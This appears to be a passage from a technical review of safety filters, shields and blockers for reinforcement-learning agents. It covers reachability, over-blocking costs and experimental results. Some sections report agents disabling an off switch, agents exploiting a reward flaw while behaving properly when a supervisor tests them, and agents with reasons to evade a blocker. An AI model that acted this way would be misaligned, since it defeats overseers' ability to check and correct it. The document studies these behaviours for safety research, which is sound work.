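Conservative concepts become less reliable as the agent becomes more capable, because an agent that searches everything the rule permits for the cheapest or fastest option may find the one strange option that is dangerous. Yudkowsky suggests that the rule should also treat an option as unusual if it is the only permitted one with the property the agent is looking for, but he doesn't say how to build such a rule.

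### Blocking early

The catastrophes in the Atari experiments are locally avoidable, which means they can be prevented by blocking an action just before they happen. Other catastrophes become unavoidable much earlier, so a blocker that waits until the last moment can't prevent them.

Let F be the set of states in which the catastrophe is happening, and let U be the set of states from which no policy can avoid reaching F. If the number of states is finite, U can be found by working backwards:

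U₀ = F

Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ, plus every state in which all available actions lead into Uₖ.

The set grows until a round adds no new states, and the final set is U. If chance affects outcomes, "lead into" becomes "might lead into", and U contains every state from which no policy can guarantee avoiding the catastrophe.

In one example, a car moves along a row of squares towards a wall. At each step the driver can raise or lower the speed by one or keep it the same, and the car then moves as many squares as its new speed. A car at speed 5 that brakes at every step moves 4, 3, 2 and then 1 squares before it stops, so it needs 10 free squares. In general, a car at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 free squares.

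The recursion reaches this figure in stages. At speed 5 with fewer than 4 free squares, the car hits the wall on the next step whatever the driver does, so these states are in U₁. With fewer than 7, even the hardest braking takes the car into U₁, so these states are in U₂ too. U₃ extends the limit to fewer than 9 free squares and U₄ to fewer than 10, after which the set stops growing at this speed. A car at speed 5 with 9 free squares is therefore already certain to crash.

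Suppose the car is at speed 4 with 14 free squares. If it speeds up to 5, it moves 5 squares and has 9 left, which is one too few to stop. Speeding up therefore belongs in the catastrophic set C and needs to be blocked, even though the wall is 14 squares away. With 15 free squares, the same action leaves exactly 10 and is harmless. If a blocker forbids speeding up from 4 to 5 whenever fewer than 20 squares are free, it blocks the action needlessly when 15 to 19 are free. Only actions that do not lead into U count as needlessly blocked, so the distance between a blocked action and the accident it prevents does not show whether the blocker is over-cautious.

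Early blocking also makes labelling harder. Shperberg and colleagues describe a chain of states in which every action leads one step closer to disaster. The mistake is the action that leads into the chain, but naively labelling the accident would mark the last action instead. They suggest finding the mistake by running a simulator backwards, or by asking experts, as aviation authorities do after a crash.

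Control engineers often compute U with a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It gives each state a value V(s), the smallest safety margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

V(s) = the smaller of ℓ(s) and the highest V(s′) that any action can reach,

where ℓ(s) is the current margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and s′ is the next state. States with a negative value lie in U. For the car, V is the number of free squares minus v(v − 1)/2, so it is −1 at speed 5 with 9 free squares.

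Always choosing the safest action would be far too cautious. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains that such a controller never lets V fall, so the car could hardly approach the wall. Engineers therefore use safety filters, which are blockers that replace an unsafe action with a safe one. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes the least restrictive filter, which takes over only when V reaches zero.

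Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an agent with a perfect filter of this kind can get as much reward in the long run as the best policy that is always safe. But exact values are practical to compute only for small problems. Oh and colleagues put the limit at about six continuous measurements, for which a grid with 100 points per measurement already has a trillion points. For larger problems, designers have to approximate U, and to avoid any misses they have to make the approximation too large rather than too small.

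### Intrinsic fear

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, used one of the simplest approximations, counting the steps before each accident. They wanted to stop agents from repeating catastrophes they had already learned to avoid. Once a neural network has learned to avoid a catastrophe, it rarely sees new examples of it, so it forgets the danger.

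Their method marks the last k states before every catastrophe as dangerous and earlier ones as safe, where k is called the fear radius. A second network, the fear model, learns from these labels to estimate the probability F(s) that a catastrophe is close. The agent then learns from the reduced reward

r − λF(s′),

where s′ is the state it has just entered and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. This discourages the agent from entering the danger zone but does not block it.

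If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone, a perfect fear model lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, this bound is a negligible 0.005. With λ = 40, which Lipton and colleagues used in a toy game, the bound is 0.4, so the guarantee is weak.

In that toy game, the agent earns more the higher it climbs a hill but dies if it goes over the edge. An ordinary agent kept dying periodically, while every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. Results on three Atari games were mixed. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear raised the reward and reduced lost lives. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary agent never scored, but the agent with intrinsic fear learned to. In Seaquest, intrinsic fear raised the reward, but the agent lost lives about as often as without it.

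The most useful finding came from Cart-Pole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With a short fear radius, some runs went well for millions of steps and others had many failures. In the bad runs, the fear model marked states as dangerous only in the last five moves before a failure. Those states were all in U, so the agent could no longer save the pole once it reached them. Lipton and colleagues then widened the radius to 20. They did not measure how many harmless states this penalised, but a fixed number of steps is bound to be crude. A radius of 20 marks all of the last 20 steps before an accident as dangerous, even if the agent could have escaped until the last five.

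### Learned safety critics

A safety critic is a network that estimates how likely each action is to end in catastrophe. Two papers from 2020 show the main ways to use one.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to overestimate risk. Training raises its estimates for actions the agent's current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded data. Estimates therefore stay high for actions that the policy would choose but the data do not cover, so the method blocks actions early and also blocks unfamiliar ones. If the estimate for an action is above a threshold, the agent draws another action, up to 100 times. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

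The threshold adjusts automatically between rounds of training. It equals (1 − γ)(χ − v), where γ is the discount factor, χ is the failure rate the designers will accept and v is the failure rate in the previous round. With χ = 0.03 and v = 0.05, the threshold is negative, so practically no action passes and the agent always takes the least risky action it has found.

They tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, including steering a car through a maze with traps, pushing a block without toppling it, and walking on four legs. It reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, and the agents' rewards were similar or better. The only sign of over-caution they report is slower learning. With a stricter limit, the agents failed less often, but their rewards rose more slowly. Even with the limit set to zero, there were quite a few failures early in training, because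 the critic learns about failures only from examples of them and had not yet learned what was dangerous.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, reduced this problem by training the critic beforehand on recorded accidents, which people can stage under supervision. Their critic computes

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · (expected Q at the next step),

where c is 1 if the current state is catastrophic and 0 if not. When Q is above a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over and steers the agent back to safety. The discount factor γ determines how early this happens. With γ = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy takes over when a certain crash is five steps away, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33, but not when it is six steps away. Unlike the fear radius, however, Q also falls if the agent is likely to escape.

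Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to accidents. On six simulated tasks, their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's, and on a real surgical robot steering around obstacles it was 3 times as high. They did not measure needless interventions directly, but a robot that avoided accidents by doing nothing would score poorly on this ratio. They also found that in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when accidents happened. The critic had detected the danger, but too late for this recovery policy to prevent the accident.

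In general, these critics estimate the risk given how the agent currently behaves, whereas U depends on the best possible behaviour. If an expert driver could avoid a skid but the recovery policy could not, the critic should block the action that leads to it, even though the action lies outside U. A better recovery policy therefore shrinks the class that has to be blocked. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recovery policies especially for tasks in which where danger begins is easier to recognise than the best policy.

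### Shields computed from a model

If designers have a model of the environment, they can compute the risk instead of learning it from accidents. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues forbid whatever could violate a written safety rule. Later shields allow a small amount of risk:

B is the set of all state-action pairs (s, a) for which the probability of catastrophe is above δ, even if the agent acts as safely as possible after taking action a.

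*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests such shields on a grid where the agent has to cross a slippery floor beside lava to reach a goal. With δ at 0.01 or 0.001, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. Without a shield, it also ended up with a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. Neither shield seems to have been too cautious for this task, but a shield with δ = 0 might be, because it forbids every step from which the agent has any chance of slipping into the lava.

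### Reducing the caution

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 aims to bring the blocked class closer to what safety requires. One approach is to search for a backup plan each time the agent proposes an action, instead of computing U in advance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes predictive safety filters, which allow an action if they can find a plan that leads from the next state to one known to be safe. For many robots, standing still is such a state.

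These filters are over-cautious whenever an escape route exists and they fail to find it. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, put a limit on this kind of error. Their filter draws N random plans and blocks the action only if all of them end in a collision. If

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

then, with probability at least 1 − β, a blocked action is one after which at most a share ε of such plans would have been safe. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this requires 757 plans. The plans also have to be long enough for the vehicle to stop. In one experiment, the robot needed 10 time steps to brake from full speed, and the filter looked 20 steps ahead.

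They placed this robot at each point of a fine grid among obstacles and counted the places where the filter intervened. It intervened at 4,717 places with 379 plans and at 4,549 with 7,569 plans, so using twenty times as many plans reduced interventions by less than 4%. An older filter, which concentrates its plans around a single route, intervened at 5,794 and 5,601 places with the same numbers of plans. Searching in more varied directions therefore reduced interventions about five times as much as adding plans did. The older filter also left the robot stuck in front of the obstacles, while the new one let it reach its goal.

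Park and colleagues then tested the filter on simulated cars at a crossroads without traffic lights, with 100 test cases for each number of cars. No collisions happened with the filter on. Every case that would have ended in a collision needed an intervention, so the number of needless interventions is the number of cases where the filter intervened minus the number that would have ended in a collision without it.

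| Cars | Cases with a collision, no filter | Cases with an intervention | Cases with only needless interventions | Share of harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4% |
| 4 | 12 | 21 | 9 | 10% |
| 5 | 15 | 38 | 23 | 27% |

Needless interventions grew much faster than collisions. With more cars, fewer of the random plans are safe, so the filter is more likely to miss the safe ones.

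Oh and colleagues tested a filter that simulates only one backup plan, a learned fallback policy that tries to stop the vehicle. On two driving tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tests, it prevented every violation in all five training runs. The filtered agents earned as much reward as unfiltered ones on one task and more on the other, which involved driving fast circles inside a square wall. Another filter needed less computation because it relied on a learned estimate of V instead of simulation. It let some violations through, but fewer than the methods without a filter. A vehicle can always stop safely in these tasks, so a single backup plan is enough.

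Other work keeps the learned estimate of V but tries to control the direction of its errors. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, design a network whose remaining errors are overly cautious. Training then enlarges the set of states it calls safe, while a search for counterexamples checks that the set does not grow too far. On a simulated quadcopter drone with ten measurements, this method led to markedly fewer collisions than earlier ones.

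*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a common problem in which correcting a network with counterexamples makes the safe set collapse. Each correction removes some states from the set. After many rounds the filter permits almost nothing, so it passes every safety check but is useless.

A learned critic's error also limits how close a shield can get to the ideal. *ProSh* (2025) shows that if the critic's error is at most Δ, the agent may exceed its risk limit by up to γΔ/(1 − γ). This excess shrinks to zero as the critic improves, but for γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 still permits an excess of about 0.1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) reports good results in practice with a critic that judges whole manoeuvres instead of single actions. On a map where the agent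 had to keep out of a military zone and away from a school during school hours, the shield cut violations by 87% and 83% compared with the only two other methods that reliably solved the task. With a critic trained in advance, violations were close to zero. The agent still learned the best policy quickly, so the shield cannot have blocked much that the agent needed.

Designers can also leave the blocked class as it is and make each intervention interfere less with the task. Shields often replace a blocked action with a random safe one. The shield in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) chooses the safe action that a short simulation predicts will serve the task best. Experiments on small grids showed that looking a few steps ahead can be enough to find the best route. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*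 (2026) describes filters that adjust the agent's action gradually as danger approaches, instead of suddenly taking control.

An agent can also learn to trigger the blocker less often. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), the main policy learns to stay where its recovery policy works. It used the recovery policy 2.1 to 4.2 times less often than a version without this feature. On a simulated four-legged robot with an unreliable recovery policy, recovery succeeded 91.3% of the time, up from 70.4%. These figures come from single training runs, so they may partly reflect luck.

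Nearly all of this work concerns vehicles, robots and games, where designers can measure distances and simulate the next few seconds. There is no formula like the one for braking distance for an agent that writes code or sends emails. *StepSafe* (2026) uses recorded runs of AI agents, each marked with the last step at which someone could still have prevented the harm. A monitor reads each run one action at a time and learns when to intervene. It gets no reward for an alarm raised after the harm has happened, and the system logs its false alarms by the type of failure reported. The marked step serves as the edge of U, but it comes from a judgement about past runs, so it can be wrong in a way that the braking distance of the car on the squares cannot.

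## What needless blocking costs the agent

All of these methods stop some harmless actions, and how much that matters depends on what the agent could have achieved with them. Let V(C) be the value of the best policy that never takes an action in C, and V(B) the value of the best policy that never takes an action in B. The cost of over-blocking is

V(C) − V(B).

If B contains C, this cost cannot be negative. Any policy that avoids B also avoids C, so the best policy that avoids B cannot be better than the best policy that avoids C.

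Blocking B loses the agent no value exactly when some best catastrophe-free policy already avoids B. The agent can still use such a policy, so V(B) is at least V(C), and we have just seen that it cannot be more. Conversely, suppose the two values are equal. Then the best policy that avoids B has value V(C), and since it also avoids C, it is a best catastrophe-free policy. This is why a learner has to keep G, the pairs that a nearly best catastrophe-free policy uses, outside the blocked class.

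A real blocker also replaces each action it stops with a fallback action. Oh and colleagues handle this in their proof by treating the blocker as part of the environment. The agent may propose anything, and the environment turns each blocked proposal into a permitted action. The agent can still take any permitted action by proposing it, and no other action ever happens. The best policy in this altered environment therefore earns the same as the best policy that avoids B. They prove this for a perfect blocker, but the same reasoning covers a wider blocked class, provided that every fallback is a permitted action. A wider class can still lower V(B), and Oh and colleagues warn that an overly restrictive one may keep the agent from doing its task well.

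The share of harmless actions that a blocker stops is a poor measure of what it costs the agent. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured how many of an agent's choices different shields let through. In one test, an agent trained only for reward had to cross a small slippery grid with a pit in it. It fell into the pit 12.5% of the time, within the 20% limit they had set. A classical shield, which stops any action that adds avoidable risk, let through only 2% of the agent's choices. A shield built from records of the agent's earlier choices let through 97% and still guaranteed that the risk stayed within the limit.

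These percentages depend on the agent as well as the shield. On a large drone-delivery map, the classical shield allowed 16% of the choices made by an agent trained only for reward and 99% of those made by an agent trained to be cautious. Neither figure measures how much the shield reduced the agent's reward, because a blocked choice may have had an equally good alternative.

Heck and colleagues also prove that some over-blocking can be unavoidable when designers tolerate some risk. Suppose an agent is equally likely to enter either of two rooms, each with a safe button and a fatal one, and the limit on its risk of death is 50%. An agent that would press the fatal button in only one room is within the limit, but the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room. If the shield allows the fatal button in both rooms, an agent that always presses it is certain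 to die. If the shield blocks the fatal button in either room, it interferes with some agent that was within the limit. This problem doesn't arise when the limit is zero, because the shield can block both fatal buttons without affecting any agent that meets the limit.

### A fork in the road

Suppose an agent at a fork can take either of two harmless routes to a goal. It earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, and the discount factor is 0.95. The short route takes 5 steps, so it is worth 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The long route takes 15 steps and is worth about 0.46.

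| Routes blocked | Value of the best permitted policy | Cost of over-blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.77 | 0 |
| Long route only | 0.77 | 0 |
| Short route only | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0 | 0.77 |

Blocking only the long route doesn't reduce the agent's return, but blocking both routes reduces it more than twice as much as blocking only the short one. We therefore can't calculate the total loss by adding up the losses from blocking each harmless action separately, because one action may be valuable only as a substitute for another. The loss also depends on how much delay matters. With a discount factor of 0.99, blocking the short route reduces the return by only 0.09.

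If we add dead-end side streets with 980 harmless steps, the map has 1,000 harmless steps in total. A blocker that stops every step in the side streets blocks 98% of harmless actions without hindering the agent, while one that stops a single unavoidable step on each route blocks only 0.2% but leaves the agent unable to complete any route.

### Long tasks

Small rates of needless blocking compound when a task has many necessary steps. Suppose a task needs 100 steps, the blocker wrongly stops each one with probability 1%, and the agent has no alternative to any of them. The chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Lowering the blocking rate to 0.1% raises that chance to about 90%, and raising it to 99% requires a blocking rate of about 0.01%.

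The two-stage blocker in Claude Code stops 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, about 67% of such tasks would succeed. With the fast filter alone, which stops 8.5%, about one task in 7,000 would succeed. Claude Code does much better than these estimates because the agent looks for another way to do a blocked step, and a person can intervene.

Wrongful blocks prevent fewer tasks from succeeding when the agent has a substitute for each step. If a task has 100 steps and the blocker wrongly stops 1% of actions, the agent completes about 37% of tasks without substitutes. With one substitute per step, and if the blocker's errors are independent, it stops both actions in only one step in 10,000, and the agent completes about 99% of tasks. However, a substitute often resembles the original, so whatever made the blocker stop one is likely to make it stop the other. An agent that rewords a blocked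 command may gain almost nothing.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are spread evenly. A 1% error rate means an average of one wrongly blocked step per task. If these errors all fell in one task out of ten, with ten blocked steps each, 90% of tasks would succeed. The remaining 10% might fail every time, which would be worse for anyone who needed those tasks. The average false-positive rate is the same in both cases, so designers also have to measure how many whole tasks succeed.

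### Blocking without losing the best action

The pruning rule of Abel and colleagues requires the designer to have value estimates that are off by at most a known amount, β. The rule blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest, so it never blocks the best action. Since this holds in every situation, a best policy remains available. As long as catastrophes lower the agent's return enough that this policy avoids them, blocking more than the catastrophic actions doesn't reduce the best return the agent can get.

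The limit on how bad an allowed action can be takes a few more steps. Take any action a that the blocker allows, let Q(a) be its true value and E(a) its estimate, and let a* be the best action in that situation. The highest estimate is at least E(a*), which is at least Q(a*) − β. E(a) is at most 2β below the highest estimate, so it is at least Q(a*) − 3β. The true value of a can be lower than its estimate by another β, which gives

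Q(a) ≥ Q(a*) − 4β.

The rule therefore blocks any catastrophic action whose value is more than 4β below the best action's. In the lava example, estimates off by 49 were good enough because 4 × 49 = 196, less than the penalty of 200.

Abel and colleagues go further and state that the agent's total value is never more than 4β below the best possible. This is true if the agent makes one poor choice and acts perfectly afterwards, because Q(a) assumes perfect behaviour after the first action. But an agent that is still learning may choose poorly again at the next step. Let D be the most it can lose from any starting situation. It loses at most 4β on the first choice and at most D from the next situation onwards, discounted by γ:

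D ≤ 4β + γD, which gives D ≤ 4β/(1 − γ).

An agent can lose this much. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between two buttons, one that gives a reward of 0.04 per press and one that gives nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, always pressing the first button is worth 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. Pressing the second button once loses only 0.04, so a blocker with estimates off by 0.01 may allow both. An agent that always presses the second button loses 0.8, twenty times the stated bound.

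With this correction, the agent still loses no reward from over-blocking, because the rewarded button is always available. The correction only weakens the rule's guarantee about an agent that has not yet learned its task.

The rule can leave the best action unblocked only because it uses estimates of value. A classifier that scores only danger cannot do this. At the fork, it might give the first step of the short route the same danger score as the first step into a dead end. Any threshold then blocks both or neither, although the agent loses 0.31 if the short route is blocked and nothing if the dead end is blocked. To block actions without losing value, designers have to know roughly what is valuable as well as what is dangerous.

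Even rough knowledge has to be right about every action, though. If a single estimate is far too high, every other action falls more than 2β below it, and the blocker allows only the overrated action, even if it is catastrophic.

### What the agent learns under a blocker

V(B) is what an agent could earn if it learned to work with the blocker perfectly. Real agents may earn less, because the blocker also changes the experience they learn from.

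In Abel and colleagues' grid world, an agent that tries to step into lava stays on its square and receives a penalty at least as bad as the lava's. It gets no signal that anyone intervened, so it experiences the block as bumping into a painful wall. This lesson is useful when the blocker is right, but if the blocker stops a harmless step through a doorway, the agent learns to avoid the doorway and may keep avoiding it after the designers have corrected the blocker.

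Abel and colleagues found no sign that such altered experience slowed learning in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong. They made it catastrophic for the paddle to exceed a speed limit, and a program blocked exactly the actions that would do so. After 400,000 actions, an agent without the blocker played almost as well as one with it, but the unblocked agent's total reward over that period was about five times worse. The program blocked no harmless actions, so the experiment doesn't measure the cost of over-blocking.

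The other experiment did block harmless actions. A simulated taxi had to pick up a passenger and take them to their destination, and the blocker stopped every attempt to drop the passenger anywhere else. The best policy never needs those drop-offs, so the agent could still learn it with them blocked, and it had fewer situations to explore. Two learning algorithms both earned substantially more total reward with the blocker than without it, and one of them practically solved the task within a few attempts.

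Oh and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they trained a simulated car to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. The agent learned in considerably fewer steps with their backup-plan filter, probably because it spent less time on driving that would have hit the wall. The filter made less difference to learning speed on a task where the car usually had a clear path to its goal.

Blocking can also prevent exploration that the agent needs. Some learning algorithms reach the best policy only if they try every action in every situation repeatedly, so designers often make the agent sometimes act at random. Langlois and Everitt (2021) point out in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this does not guarantee enough exploration when something can change the agent's actions before they take effect. If the blocker always stops the step into a corridor, the agent learns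 nothing about what lies beyond it, however often it tries to enter. This does no harm while the corridor stays closed. But if the designers later narrow the blocked class to allow that step, the agent has to learn about the corridor from scratch.

### Agents that fail to adapt

An agent may keep proposing actions that the blocker stops. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) describe a common result called chattering, in which the agent repeatedly pushes towards a limit and the filter pushes it back, so a drone jerks along instead of flying smoothly. When they trained a small drone to follow a path and added the filter only afterwards, it tracked the path poorly. Training with the filter in place made it fly more smoothly and follow the path better. However, an agent trained this way may come to depend on the filter and do badly without it.

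Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, measured how much this adaptation helps. They used a learned filter while training a simulated car to drive in a circle without leaving a permitted area. A policy trained with the filter in place earned an average reward of 19.2, while one trained without experiencing the filter's corrections earned 9.0 under the filter. The second policy also broke the safety rule in about 1.6% of runs, while the first never did. A designer who saw only the 9.0 might blame an over-cautious filter, even though a policy that had learned to work with the filter earned more than twice as much.

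A blocker can prevent an agent from learning which way to change its actions. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose a steering command is safe between −1 and 1, and the best command is 0.8. Whether the agent proposes 2.9, 3 or 3.1, the filter changes the command to 1, and the reward is the same. Many learning algorithms improve a policy by making small changes in whichever direction raises the reward. Here no small change affects the reward, so an agent that proposes 3 can keep doing so indefinitely.

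The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as

w · (proposed action − executed action)².

With w = 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 for proposing 3 and 0.361 for proposing 2.9, so the agent can now reduce it by moving towards the safe range. In principle the penalty does not change which behaviour is best, because the agent can avoid it by proposing the best permitted action directly. In practice, w needs tuning. Markgraf and colleagues found that suitable penalties helped both when designers treated the filter as part of the environment and when they built it into the policy.

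A filter that picks the nearest permitted action can also lose reward because the nearest action may not be the most useful one. At the fork, the permitted action closest to "take the short route" might be a turn into a dead end beside it. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of filters that minimise the change to the current action without regard to what happens later.

### Agents that adapt by evading the blocker

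Whether an agent adapts to a blocker depends partly on its learning algorithm. Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms in settings where the action carried out could differ from the one the agent chose, and the agent learned from the action carried out. They proved that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever changed the agent's actions. A variant of Sarsa that they call Virtual Sarsa does the same. Empirical Sarsa takes into account later changes but not changes to the current action. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most reward, so they take every change into account.

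An agent that ignores changes can lose a lot from a needless block. If it already knows the value of the short route at the fork, it keeps choosing that route even when a blocker makes it wait each time. It then earns nothing, although the long route is open and worth 0.46.

Agents that take changes into account can adapt in ways the designers do not want. In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real, with a 10% chance of getting the opposite of its choice. Doing the task properly earned 0 in the simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 in the simulation and 3 for real. Before letting the agent act for real, a supervisor ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor forced the agent to abort the real task, with a penalty of 3.

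| Algorithm | What the agent chose | Average reward implied |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | The real task, exploiting the flaw in both settings | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | The simulation, exploiting the flaw in both settings | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | The real task, exploiting the flaw there but behaving properly in the simulation | 2.7 |

Each algorithm made the same choices in all 100 training runs. An honest agent would have earned 1.8 on average. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably the best choices despite their low rewards, because they expose the flaw to the supervisor instead of hiding it.

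The same difference appeared in two small navigation games. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled an off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

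If designers record the action that the agent proposed, even an agent trained with Q-learning learns to work around the blocker as part of its environment. This helps the agent find the long route at the fork, but it also gives the agent a reason to disable the blocker if it can. By escaping only the needless blocks, the agent could gain at most V(C) − V(B), the cost of over-blocking. A blocker that leaves good alternatives open therefore gives the agent less reason to evade it.

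### Measured losses in recent experiments

Zhang and colleagues give one of the clearest measurements of how much a stricter filter reduces an agent's performance. A simulated humanoid robot had to walk at a given speed without entering areas that represented the space around people. They compared their learned filter with a cruder one that limited the robot's speed using a much simplified model of how it moves. At its strictest setting, the crude filter did not let the robot move any closer to a protected area. Each row in the table averages 4,096 runs.

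| Filter | Runs without a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Crude, strictest setting | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| Crude, second setting | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Crude, third setting | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Crude, loosest setting | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| Learned | 99.95% | 2,365 |

The two strictest settings of the crude filter were equally safe in this test, with about 2 violations each, so the 88-point difference in reward between them appears to come from needless blocking. The third setting raised the reward by another 180 points but increased violations to about 12. That may be a good trade if a violation means bumping gently into a box, but not if it means killing someone.

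The learned filter and the strictest crude filter had equal measured safety, but the learned filter reduced the robot's reward by about 3% from its unfiltered level, while the crude filter reduced it by about 14%. Over-blocking explains only part of that difference, because the robot trained with the learned filter in place, whereas the crude filter corrected a policy that had trained without it. Comparing against unfiltered reward also overstates the loss from both filters, because the unfiltered robot earned some of its reward by walking where it should not.

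In a harder version of the task, each run began with a push. The learned filter kept the robot out of the protected areas in 85.5% of runs, against 84.5% for the strictest crude filter, but its average reward was 80 instead of 115.5. The robot often gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area. Some of these falls prevented a violation, so the lost reward was not necessarily needless, but the average does not show how many falls the robot could have avoided.

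Blocking can reduce an agent's reward much more when data is scarce. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents that learn from a fixed set of records instead of by trial and error. With small datasets, the shielded agents settled on safe policies that earned barely more than zero. They fell short of what a well-informed agent could earn, which is the comparison in V(C) − V(B), but they did better than the unshielded agents. The average of the worst 1% of results with a shield was better than the average of all results without one.

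A filter can also be needlessly restrictive even when it has enough data. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the effect of removing one term from the filter's training objective in a pole-balancing task. The filter still worked, but it restricted the agent more and the agent performed worse, which checking only for accidents would not have revealed.

These experiments mostly use short tasks in which a robot can slow down, wait or go around. They support the claim that a cautious blocker can block actions without hurting the agent's performance much when the agent has alternatives and has learned to use them. They are weaker evidence about tasks with a hundred necessary steps and no substitutes.

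### Situations with no permitted action

V(B) is defined only if at least one policy avoids the blocked class B. No such policy exists if B covers every action in a situation the agent cannot avoid. Doing nothing counts as one of those actions, since a car that receives no command, for example, keeps rolling.

For this reason, Alshiekh and colleagues require a shield to leave at least one action available at every step. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a condition that ensures this. A shield is non-blocking if every choice it allows is certain to lead to a situation where it allows at least one choice, so an agent that has obeyed the shield so far can always continue to obey it.

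Designers can repair a shield that lacks this property by working backwards, as they do when they compute the set U of situations from which catastrophe is unavoidable. They find every situation with no permitted action, block the actions that might lead there, and repeat until nothing changes. Suppose a blocker forbids a robot from being within half a metre of a person, whether it moves or stands still. If people might enter a narrow corridor from both ends, the robot could be left with no permitted action, so the repaired blocker forbids it from entering the corridor at all. If the corridor is the only way to the storeroom, this modest margin around people makes any task in the storeroom impossible. The repair might even block every action in the robot's starting position.

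A blocker can also make the agent less safe if its fallback is harmful. Suppose a car is on a level crossing with a train coming, and a person steps into the road a few metres ahead. The car could creep forward off the tracks without touching the person, but the blocker blocks all movement near people. Its fallback is to wait, so it replaces a harmless action with a catastrophic one. B must therefore contain C, and the fallback must also lie outside C in every situation where the blocker might use it, including those where it blocks an action needlessly. Widening B makes this harder to ensure, because the agent then needs the fallback in more kinds of situation.

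When no action passes the blocker's test, the agent still has to do something. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that then takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. However, the paper recommends a softer shield that makes dangerous-looking actions less likely without ruling them out, partly because prediction errors can make a strict filter reject everything. A softer shield is reasonable when the agent is allowed a limited amount of minor harm, but it does not suit catastrophes, since an action with even a small probability will eventually happen if the agent has enough opportunities.

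Zhang and colleagues build the choice of the least harmful action into the filter itself. Their filter trades off the size of the correction against the predicted harm, giving harm a large weight λ. It searches for a safe action close to the one the agent proposed. If no action is safe, the harm term dominates and the filter moves towards the action with the lowest predicted harm. If the filter finds the exact optimum, the predicted harm exceeds the minimum by at most d²/λ, where d is the largest possible difference between two actions.

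The filter was tested on a simulated vehicle that had to stay between two boundaries. In 350 of 4,096 runs, the vehicle started so fast and so close to a boundary that it could not avoid crossing. The filter braked hard from the start, and the vehicle overshot by an average of 0.15, the same as with the mathematically best controller. A strict rule against crossing would have left the filter with no action to choose in these runs, even though braking late or not at all would have made the overshoot much larger.

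## Two experiments that measured the trade

Most shields for robots block actions based on distances and speeds. In two experiments, from 2017 and 2022, the blockers could learn only from people's judgements, and their designers deliberately made them about as cautious as the task allowed. In the earlier one, the Atari study by Saunders and colleagues, a neural network took over from a person who had been blocking an agent's dangerous moves.

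### Three Atari games

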